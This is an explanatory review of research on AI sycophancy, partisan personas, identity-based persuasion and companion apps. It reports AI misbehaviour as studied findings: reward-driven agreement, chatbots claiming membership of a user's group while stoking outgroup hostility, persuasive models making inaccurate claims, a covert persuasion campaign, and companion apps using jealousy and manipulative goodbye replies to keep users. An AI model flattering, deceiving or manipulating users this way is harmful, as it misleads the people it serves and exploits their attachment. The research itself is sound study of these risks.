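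To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, while the correcting replies scored higher on most. When they had a model write several replies and keep the highest-scoring one, it became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

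Political questions often have no correct answer for raters to reward instead of agreement. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the bias favors whatever side the user is on. Even a politically balanced set of raters could teach a model to agree with both socialist and libertarian users.

But most of the agreement may not come from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test gave the model a description of a user's background and beliefs, a question about politics, philosophy or language technology, and two answers to choose from. The table shows how often the model chose the user's side.

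| Model | After learning to predict text | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Before assistant training, the models sided with the user about 71% of the time, perhaps because a text that opens with a person's beliefs usually goes on to agree with them. Training on example answers raised the figure in all three models. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons across this and two other tests of sycophancy, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

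The two papers are compatible, since Shapira and colleagues explain how ratings can amplify agreement and Yang and colleagues measure how much agreement was already there. The models Yang and colleagues studied are far smaller than a leading commercial chatbot, whose developer may weight ratings more heavily. Still, their result shifts some responsibility from users who like flattery to developers who choose the example answers.

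Sycophancy is still universal in current products, though it doesn't seem to be growing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations each model offered for and against what a person was already leaning toward. It covered models available up to September 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model offered more considerations in favor, and newer models were no more one-sided than older ones.

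### Working out who the user is

A model can agree with a user's opinion only after the user expresses one, but it can often guess the user's group much earlier. A mention of Ramadan, a visa renewal or deer season can suggest a group even when the user hasn't stated an identity.

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can guess Americans' political party from their online posts. They gave GPT-4o and a small open model posts by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and by about 2,000 Reddit users whose party the researchers inferred from the partisan forum where they were popular. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would get about 0.5 here and perfect guessing would get 1.

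GPT-4o did only moderately well when given a single text, scoring 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. It did better when the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each person. Using only nonpolitical posts, it then scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, compared with 0.750 and 0.829 for political posts. On Debate.org, arguments about religion were nearly as revealing as those about politics, while those about sports, music and films were less so. Useful clues included names that have become politically charged, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

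Fellow partisans had consistently upvoted the Reddit users in the study, so their party was probably easier to guess than an average voter's. Even for them, a score of 0.8 means getting roughly one person in five wrong. A chatbot that made this many mistakes would address some Democrats as fellow Republicans, and would probably drive users away. The study covered only party, and religion or nationality might be easier or harder to guess.

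Many chatbots now remember facts about a user between conversations. Guesses about a user's group improve when they draw on several posts, which suggests that a chatbot with months of conversation would guess better than one with a single message. It would also keep a wrong guess until somebody corrected it.

Telling a chatbot the user's group is enough to change its reply. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on invented news items about 450 political dilemmas. In one condition, the system prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine American political types, such as "Committed Conservatives", though the user offered no opinion. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

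All 13 models moved toward the views they associated with the user's type. The most changeable moved up to 9 points to the right for some types and 7 to the left for others, while the steadiest covered a range of about 4 points. The models that responded most to a label tended to respond least to a stated opinion, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other. When a user described as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, two of the models moved almost 7 points to the right, following the stereotype over what the user wrote.

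These shifts might be hard for a user to notice. The judges found that models treated one side as obviously right in 38% of replies when the user had stated an opinion, against 18% when the model knew nothing about the user. A label alone raised this only to 30%, although the overall stance had clearly moved. The researchers told the models to give an opinion and not to mention the user's background, which is a bit artificial, and they supplied the label instead of leaving the model to guess it. A real chatbot would have to guess the label and then adapt its reply to it, so errors in the guess would carry over into the reply.

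### Partisan and sectarian personas

An operator can make a chatbot speak as one of the user's group from the start. If the system prompt says that the model is a lifelong union member, or a traditional Catholic who is tired of being lectured by secular elites, the model will usually play the part. The social network Gab runs an openly right-wing chatbot called Arya.

*Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) measured how assigning GPT-4o a political party affected its views. By default, the model supported liberal values and moderately opposed conservative ones. A Republican identity raised its support for Republican statements by 2.43 points, while a Democratic identity raised its support for Democratic statements by only 0.41, mainly because that support was already high.

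Personas also change how a model talks about other people. In a 2025 study by Prama and colleagues, models given a conservative or liberal persona showed more group bias than the same models without one. The conservative persona produced more hostility toward the outgroup, and the liberal persona produced more warmth toward its own side. An operator who wanted only a friendly fellow partisan might therefore get some hostility as well.

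In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They found that one model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. They argue that a model has no single ideology, only different patterns of answers for different roles and instructions. A chatbot's persona therefore does not hide the model's real politics. Instructions also affect influence, since only models told to argue one side measurably moved voters in their experiment.

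Fine-tuning is more thorough than writing a system prompt, as the models trained on partisan Twitter posts showed. It takes more data and skill, but a fine-tuned model keeps its slant even without instructions.

A model given a persona still shifts toward the user's views. Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona and then added the user's identity or opinion. The persona changed the models' starting positions but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's information moved them. A chatbot with a right-wing persona would presumably still move further right with a right-wing user.

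### One complaint, three replies

Suppose a shopkeeper tells a chatbot that the council plans to replace forty parking spaces on Mill Street with a bike lane. Her customers drive, she adds, and "nobody asked us". A neutral reply might be:

> Losing those spaces could cost you customers who drive. The council may expect fewer accidents or more visitors by bike. You can ask for its reasons, and for any estimate of the effect on shops, before you object.

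A reply that mirrors her view might be:

> You're right, this is a terrible plan. The council clearly didn't think about shops like yours, and it should have asked you first. Object now, before it's too late.

The reply no longer gives possible reasons for the bike lane, and it presents a guess about the council's motives as fact. But it still refers only to "you" and "the council", without placing the shopkeeper in a group. Rewarded agreement is enough to explain this reply, because she had made her opinion plain. If she had only asked what the plan was, a stored profile describing her as a conservative business owner or an instruction from a campaign against the bike lane could have had a similar effect.

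The last version uses group language:

> They've done it to us again. We built this street, and they'd sooner please cyclists who moved here last year. If we don't stand together now, they'll come for the rest of the town.

The chatbot lies when it includes itself in the shopkeeper's "us", since it has never built a street or sold anything on one. It has also added an outgroup she never mentioned, a history of wrongs and a threat to the whole town, and it no longer addresses her practical problem, the parking. A shared fate and an immoral outgroup both increased bias in the minimal group experiments, and fusion theorists expect a threat to turn devotion into hostility.

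The phrases come from the training text, which is full of local quarrels, but that alone wouldn't put them in a reply to a stranger. Training that rewards agreement might gradually bring them out if she kept talking about "us" and "them" for an hour. The mention of newcomers on bicycles could be a guess about whom a person like her resents. A persona is the most likely explanation for a reply like this to her first message.

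No one can tell the cause from a single reply, but someone with access to the system could find it by changing one thing at a time. They could remove the system prompt, clear the memory, or send the same message as a cyclist who supports the plan. If the chatbot wrote "we cyclists" to the cyclist, it would be following the user. If it sided with the shopkeepers whoever was asking, someone had probably instructed it to.

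### Deliberate design and accidental drift

When a developer deliberately designs a chatbot to speak as a member of a group, there is evidence outside the conversation, in a system prompt, training examples or an email about what the bot is for. The chatbot also tends to speak this way from the first message and to favor the same group whoever the user is. When a chatbot drifts into this by accident, the change builds up over a conversation and differs from user to user, so a developer who reads only first replies will miss it.

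How often general-purpose chatbots start saying "we" as if they belonged to the user's group is unknown. Hu and colleagues studied real conversations with ChatGPT and other models. In the models' writing, the odds of being positive were 80% higher for "We are" sentences than for "They are" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 57% higher for "They are" sentences. Users were more hostile than the models, and the second difference was 158% in their writing. But many "We are" sentences in such conversations are probably part of a cover letter or company web page that the user had asked for, so the results don't show how often a model included itself in the user's group. They also don't show whether hostile users made the models more hostile, although Hu and colleagues raise the possibility.

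Some cases are partly designed and partly unintended. A company might notice that users stay longer with a version that agrees with them, and release it without discussing group identity. An operator might ask for a chatbot that talks like a friendly local and get one that also expresses dislike of newcomers. Users can also set up a persona themselves, by telling a chatbot to talk like a fellow veteran. That is deliberate, but the user designed the persona and knows that the "we" is pretend.

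## Persuasion through shared identity

Telling a shopkeeper that "they've done it to us again" would be an easy way for an AI to influence her, if it worked. The experiments that come closest to testing this have varied which side an AI seems to be on, had it argue about who counts as "us", or given it information about the user. They show that an AI has less influence on people who distrust the side it seems to be on. There is much less evidence that an AI gains influence by seeming to be on the user's side. Most of the persuasion seems to come from ordinary factual claims and arguments, some of them false.

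### Distrust of the other side

A source cue is information about who is speaking, such as their party or group, that changes how people receive a message. These cues can strongly influence humans. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 version of Asch's conformity experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the people giving wrong answers belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when they belonged to an outgroup.

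In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for a similar effect with ChatGPT. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement with one of these beliefs from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds, and rated it again. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

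The screen that participants saw before the conversation varied by group. The first group saw no warning, and the second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The third read that ChatGPT had learned from sources slanted toward the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning as the third, plus facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, such as his political donations. They also saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were likely to mind more.

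Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on average. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so that warning reduced persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). The lighter warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants gave up their belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest one. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect, so participants apparently objected only to bias against themselves.

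In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more than the others and argued back more, as they might with a human opponent, rather than disengaging or dismissing what ChatGPT told them. The warnings worked about equally well on strong and weak partisans, and it made no clear difference whether the participant's own party tends to hold the mistaken belief. This suggests people were reacting to the speaker more than defending their party's doctrine.

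But 0.86 points is still a large shift after three rounds of chat with a machine that people had just learned to distrust. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models moved people's opinions and budget choices toward the model's side, even when that went against the person's own party. Noticing the bias gave people little protection. The two results are reasonably consistent if suspicion reduces an argument's effect without eliminating it.

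DiGiuseppe and Robison tested distrust of an outgroup source but had no condition in which ChatGPT seemed to be on the participant's side, so the penalty they found doesn't show that a shared identity would make ChatGPT more persuasive. Most people in the unwarned group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that this apparent neutrality may be one reason AI persuades people. If they are right, a chatbot that presents itself as a fellow Republican replaces the trust people place in a neutral machine with the trust they place in an ally. It may gain very little influence by doing this, and it will lose influence over any Democrats who are listening.

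Source cues may be more useful to politicians for discrediting other people's chatbots. A party that persuades its supporters that popular AI systems belong to the enemy makes those supporters harder to correct, and it doesn't need its own chatbot to do so. American politicians have already started. Trump has called AI "woke", and some prominent Democrats have warned that it reproduces the prejudices in its training data. Such warnings can be accurate, and the ones in this experiment contained only true statements about Altman.

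### Looking for an ingroup bonus

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether shared identity makes a chatbot more persuasive. In the study, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. A chatbot then discussed the issue with them for up to four exchanges. It spoke as a member of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

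Participants' own positions barely moved in any of the four conditions, whereas a fellow partisan with extra influence should have been able to pull people toward a position they had rejected. People whose "fellow Democrat" or "fellow Republican" disagreed with them felt slightly less warm toward their own party, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, than people whose fellow partisan agreed. They also came to see their party as further from their own views.

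This result doesn't rule out the bonus. Participants had picked issues they cared about, which are hard to shift in four exchanges, and about a quarter of them misread the chatbot's position. Kim and colleagues were also studying hostility between the parties, not trying to make the chatbot as persuasive as possible. They didn't test a chatbot without a party, so their experiment can't show whether an ally persuades better than a neutral machine. To find out, someone would need to give the same arguments to three groups, telling one that the chatbot shares their politics, another that it opposes them, and the third nothing about its politics.

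The clearer advantage of a chatbot from the user's own party was that people liked it. Participants were most satisfied when such a chatbot also agreed with them. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.80 points lower when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, but only 0.28 points lower when one from the other party agreed. Agreement therefore affected satisfaction more than the party label did. The label mattered more for willingness to have more discussions of this kind, which was 0.23 points lower when a chatbot from their own party disagreed and 0.63 points lower when one from the other party agreed. So a shared identity might help a chatbot keep its users even if it doesn't change their minds, and a company that measures only satisfaction and return visits would end up favoring chatbots that share their users' party and agree with them.

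A small finding in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a bot can be more persuasive when it appears balanced than when it appears loyal to the user's political side. In an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 American election, a bot sent some participants accurate information about political claims, drawing on news outlets from the left, right and center. People's beliefs became more accurate, and they shifted most when the bot's message carried cues from a mix of left- and right-leaning sources. Proma and colleagues didn't set out to test this comparison, so the finding is only a hint.

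### Treating an AI as a member of the group

An AI can benefit from being "one of us" only if people are willing to count a machine as a member of a group. Researchers can test this with economic games, which show what people do with money when they think one of the players is an AI.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points worth real money. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but each saw the other two labelled as human or AI and didn't know their own label.

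In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. Players labelled AI were also left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in deals that included them. The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds with the same partners. Describing the AI as bargaining on behalf of a person didn't help much either, so people who send an AI to negotiate for them may get worse deals.

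The gap in earnings was 0.44 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the average ingroup favoritism of 0.32 that Balliet and colleagues found between human groups. The two figures measure different things, but an AI label seems to work somewhat like an outgroup label. Godazgar and colleagues note that participants might instead have expected an AI to bargain differently, or thought that a machine had no claim to a fair share.

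The penalty can also disappear. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people in groups of four, each made up of three humans and a simple program that participants believed to be either a person or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Each token contributed returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who gave it, so the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything, but each player could earn more by keeping their own tokens.

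The label made no detectable difference, and any effect on contributions was probably smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. Each participant then played a separate game with another member of the group, and those whose group had included a supposed AI were not detectably less cooperative than the others. In the main game, players responded mainly to how much the group had contributed in the previous round. But they saw only the group's total, so they couldn't reward or punish the AI separately. In the bargaining game, by contrast, each offer went to a particular player.

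A chatbot in a private conversation is always the one being judged, so the bargaining result is probably the better guide. It suggests that a chatbot claiming to be "one of us" starts at a disadvantage compared with a human making the same claim. But neither experiment gave the AI a nationality, party or faith in common with the other players, and any of these might have made up for its being a machine.

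### Redrawing the boundary between "us" and "them"

A chatbot could use group identity without joining the user's group, by trying to change who the user thinks belongs to it. Psychologists call this recategorization and have studied it mostly as a way to reduce prejudice. According to Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common ingroup identity model, people who come to see outsiders as members of their own group will start to favor them too. A White American who thinks of a Mexican immigrant as a fellow American should therefore be more willing to help him.

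Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tested whether a chatbot could bring this about or do the reverse. They analysed the responses of 658 White American adults who were not of Latin American descent. Each first wrote a sentence or two about how Americans and Latin American immigrants could best live together, then had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which replied in about 150 words each time.

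The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the chatbot. The common identity version argued that immigrants and other Americans are a single group with shared challenges and a shared future. The dual identity version argued that someone can be fully American and fully Latin American at once. The separate identity version stressed language barriers, clashing values and the friction these might cause. The control version changed the subject to technology in daily life.

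Afterwards, participants answered questions about their views of immigrants, how much they valued diversity, and how likely they were to give to immigrants or act on their behalf, such as by signing a petition. They could also leave an email address for up to three organizations that help immigrants. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each version and the control. Bold figures are statistically significant.

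| Outcome | Common identity | Dual identity | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees immigrants as a separate group | **−0.32** | **−0.29** | −0.04 |
| Sees them as both American and a distinct group | 0.07 | **0.39** | 0.10 |
| Sees them simply as Americans | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Believes that diversity is good for society | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Willing to give | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
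| Willing to take action | **0.24** | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Email sign-ups | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

Both inclusive versions made people less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group. The larger effect is the same size as the average ingroup favoritism that Balliet and colleagues found, which is respectable for five rounds of chat. But the common identity version failed in its aim of making people more likely to see immigrants simply as Americans, so weakening a group boundary appears to be easier than removing it.

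The effects on helping were weak. Willingness to take action rose after the common identity conversation, but a test across all four versions found no significant difference. With 21 comparisons in the table, about one would look significant by chance alone. Sign-ups didn't change, but they were low in every version, with an average of 0.26 organizations out of three, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

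### The failed attention checks

After the conversation, participants had to say what the chatbot had mostly talked about. Jeboda and colleagues had announced in advance that they would exclude anyone who answered incorrectly. The share who did was 2% in the control group, 8.2% in the separate identity group, 25.4% in the dual identity group and 65.2% in the common identity group.

The chatbot presented the common identity version clearly, since two people who didn't know which version they were reading correctly identified 97.6% of those conversations. But many participants confused the two inclusive versions, and 30.4% of the common identity group chose the description of dual identity. The researchers therefore accepted either answer from that group, which cut its failure rate to 34.8%. The original rule would have left only about 71 of roughly 200 people in the group.

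The change was sensible and Jeboda and colleagues disclosed it, but they made it after seeing the data. Even under the relaxed rule, they dropped about a third of the common identity group and almost none of the control group. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if roughly the same kinds of people stay in each. People who could correctly describe the common identity conversation may have been more attentive than average, or more sympathetic to its message, and either could produce part of the difference in the table.

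Jeboda and colleagues also ran the analysis with the original rule. The effects on how people categorized immigrants held up. But a statistical model had linked the inclusive conversations to seeing immigrants as less separate, and that view to greater willingness to act, and the second link was no longer significant. There is therefore reasonable evidence that a chatbot can weaken the distinction between "us" and "them", but poor evidence that this leads people to help anyone.

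### Why the divisive result is only mildly reassuring

The separate identity version had almost no effect on any outcome. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that people may resist openly adversarial talk, and that a single conversation may be better at weakening boundaries than at building them. That would be good news, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it.

The chatbot had instructions to rely on arguments and avoid emotional appeals. This kept the versions comparable, but it also removed most of what a demagogue would use. In research on minimal groups and identity fusion, talk of loyalty, immoral outsiders and danger increases bias or hostility. A calm argument that two cultures may not mix well is a weak substitute for such talk. The chatbot also spoke to participants as an AI discussing a topic, not as a fellow White American with a grievance.

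Participants had also heard the divisive arguments before. American politicians were fiercely attacking Latin American immigration at the time of the experiment, so the control group had presumably absorbed plenty of such material too. The result would then mean that five more rounds added little to what participants already knew. It wouldn't tell us how a chatbot could affect a user's view of an outgroup they had never thought about, like the cyclists on Mill Street.

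The result also does not rule out a small effect. The range of plausible values includes an increase in perceived separateness of about 0.17 standard deviations, roughly half the size of the improvement in the common identity group. The study measured how people categorized immigrants and whether they would help them, so it could have missed an increase in anger or fear.

Within the separate identity group, participants whose messages were more similar to the chatbot's script tended to be less willing to help immigrants (a correlation of −.27) and to act on their behalf (−.21). These correlations can't show whether the chatbot persuaded participants or they already held those views.

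### Giving the outgroup a voice

A chatbot can also change how people feel about an outgroup without asking them to stop seeing it as an outgroup. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that spoke as a typical supporter of the other party. The researchers recruited 3,960 Democrats and Republicans across five studies.

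People found talking to the AI less unpleasant than talking to a real opponent. The researchers offered participants a choice between a three-minute political conversation and time spent thinking about their own death. On average, participants would accept 9.65 minutes of thinking about death to avoid a human from the other party, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid the AI.

The conversations made people warmer toward the other side. In one study, Democrats who had talked to a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In another study, 67% of people who had talked to an opposing chatbot about immigration chose to talk to a real opponent rather than think about death, compared with 61% of the control group. They had to go through with their choice,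 which makes this better evidence than a questionnaire. But the warmth mostly faded within a week, and Kim and colleagues likewise found that warmer feelings toward the other party had gone after a month.

The improvement seems to have come mainly from people learning more about the other party's views. Democrats had believed Republicans were much more hostile to green products than they are. The chatbot also exaggerated, expressing more extreme views than the average Republican, but it was closer to the truth than the Democrats' own guesses. Someone who already had an accurate picture of the other party could come away with a less accurate one.

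This is consistent with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that people resist an AI from the other side. Their participants were told they were wrong about economics. People distrust an AI from the other party on a policy question like rent control, but they more readily accept it as a source on what that party's members think.

### Tailoring the message to the user

The largest test so far found that tailoring arguments to individual users adds very little to AI persuasion. People who worry about this risk often imagine a system that uses what it knows about a person's age, party and fears, and identity would be the obvious basis for such an argument.

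*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the other two, they also used details such as age, gender, ideology and party, either to train the model on personalized conversations or to train a second model that picked the reply most likely to persuade that person.

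On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a model to give people facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could, about five times the average gain from personalization. In total, models told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told to be as persuasive as they could.

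Hackenburg and colleagues also tested rhetorical strategies that psychologists had recommended. One was moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of values the listener already holds, for instance by defending environmental rules to a conservative as a matter of purity or patriotism. This is probably the closest of the tested strategies to an appeal to group identity. Another was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences without judging them. Both did significantly worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

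The likely reason is that these strategies left less room for information. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Few people can check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, and a false statistic presumably persuades people as well as a true one if they don't check it.

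By this measure, the angriest of the three replies to the shopkeeper is poor persuasion, because it contains no claims she could check. An operator who wanted to turn her against the bike lane would do better with a dozen figures on lost trade, accurate or not. The operator could also add "we" to those figures, a combination Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could change people's preferences between candidates, where party loyalty should matter more than it does for most policies. The models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They changed people's preferences, mainly with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, the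 models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so its success didn't depend on their mistaking it for a disinterested friend.

Other research on tailoring is more mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions studies in which messages matched to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones, and one in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. But beating humans doesn't show that the demographic information was responsible. Proma and colleagues' study has a similar problem. Their bot tailored its messages to every recipient, so any improvement could have come from the accurate information alone.

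*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives an example of how studies without a comparison group can mislead. In three political experiments, a chatbot adapted its answers to every participant's stated preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that received unpersonalized answers, and it found that personalization did not help.

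One reason for the small gain may be that people who disagree with a chatbot usually explain why. By its second reply, even a model that began with no information about them can answer their particular objection. If so, a profile compiled in advance would be more useful for a leaflet or an advertisement, where the reader can't reply.

Style seems to affect how people feel about a chatbot more than what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people discuss a charity with chatbots across eight different personalities. The personality changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how competent they thought it was, but the overall combination of traits didn't affect their donation decisions. Language models also build rapport without being asked. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models answer posts from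 a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every answer signalled trust in the other person, often with the phrase in the paper's title. Such language was rare in the human comments that had changed somebody's mind, which more often offered knowledge or pointed out common ground.

Personalization differs from shared identity, though. A model can tailor its arguments to a trade unionist, for example by focusing on wages, without claiming to be one. Hackenburg's experiments are strong evidence against the idea that knowing the user is the key to persuasion, but they are less informative about chatbots that present themselves as members of the user's group. The main evidence on those chatbots is still Kim's experiment, in which nobody's position changed much.

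### Persuasion in everyday use

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

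The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open attempt at persuasion, in a survey at the end, moved another group's opinions by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the campaign's effect was about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open attempt's was about 21.

The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After eight weeks, 40% of the people it was supposed to influence had never had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage this. If only the other 60% were affected, the average effect on them was about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks in replies about topics such as household budgets are evidently less persuasive than an argument.

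In Velez and colleagues' experiment, weeks of familiarity slightly raised people's trust in the assistant, and it could draw on what it knew about them, but this didn't make its asides persuasive. That assistant had no group identity. A chatbot that openly speaks for a party or a church would have far more opportunities to persuade, because people would come to it to talk about politics or religion. Most of them would already agree with it, however, so it would have more chances to strengthen their convictions than to convert them.

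Personalization may affect how users relate to an AI more than it strengthens the AI's arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which personalization had no effect on users' social and emotional health, but led them to see the AI more as a friend and less as a tool.

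## Companionship, loneliness and continued use

A person who thinks of an AI as a friend has a reason to open the app even when they have nothing to ask it. Companies that sell AI companions depend on this. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) explain in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and that many users eventually leave even though sessions are long. A user who stays attached for another month is worth more to the company, whether or not the user is better off.

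*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year. Most of this use involved general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship.

### How a companion encourages attachment

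Baumeister and Leary argue that belonging requires frequent, pleasant contact within a lasting bond of mutual care. A companion app can imitate all of these. It is available at any hour and never loses patience. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika for *Digital Companionship* and found that these qualities appealed to them. An app's memory of past conversations makes the bond seem lasting. Replika lets users name their companion, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and its affectionate replies are easy to mistake for care.

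Some AI companions also claim a special bond with the user. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) catalogs harmful behavior by Replika, including statements such as "I'll do anything to make you stay with me" and expressions of jealousy when users talked about people in their lives. The jealousy seems worse than the clinginess because it could discourage relationships that would make users need the companion less.

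Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial of how this kind of behavior affects people. Every weekday, 2,028 adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes. The researchers set the model's warmth at five levels by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings and described experiences they had never had, while the coldest were formal and impersonal.

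The warm versions of the AI made participants feel more understood than the cold versions did (by 10 points out of 100) and sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points). Participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but warmth moved their view 14 points toward "friend". Warmth did not make the AI seem more helpful.

The appeal of a warm AI faded faster than people's attachment to it. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet at the end of the month, those who had used a warm version were more interested in having an AI companion in future than those who had used a cold one. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting their AI more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead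 of a cold one would produce one additional case of this pattern.

Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was more than halfway from unmodified Llama to the level where attachment peaked. The usual training methods may be partly responsible, since they rely on people's ratings of short conversations, and warmth appeals most in the first few conversations.

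Participants whose AI could remember earlier conversations clearly noticed this, but they found the AI no more likable or engaging. Even without memory, warm versions seemed more personalized than cold ones.

### Replies to goodbyes

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11–23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

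They then tested how six popular companion apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app and send a goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies.

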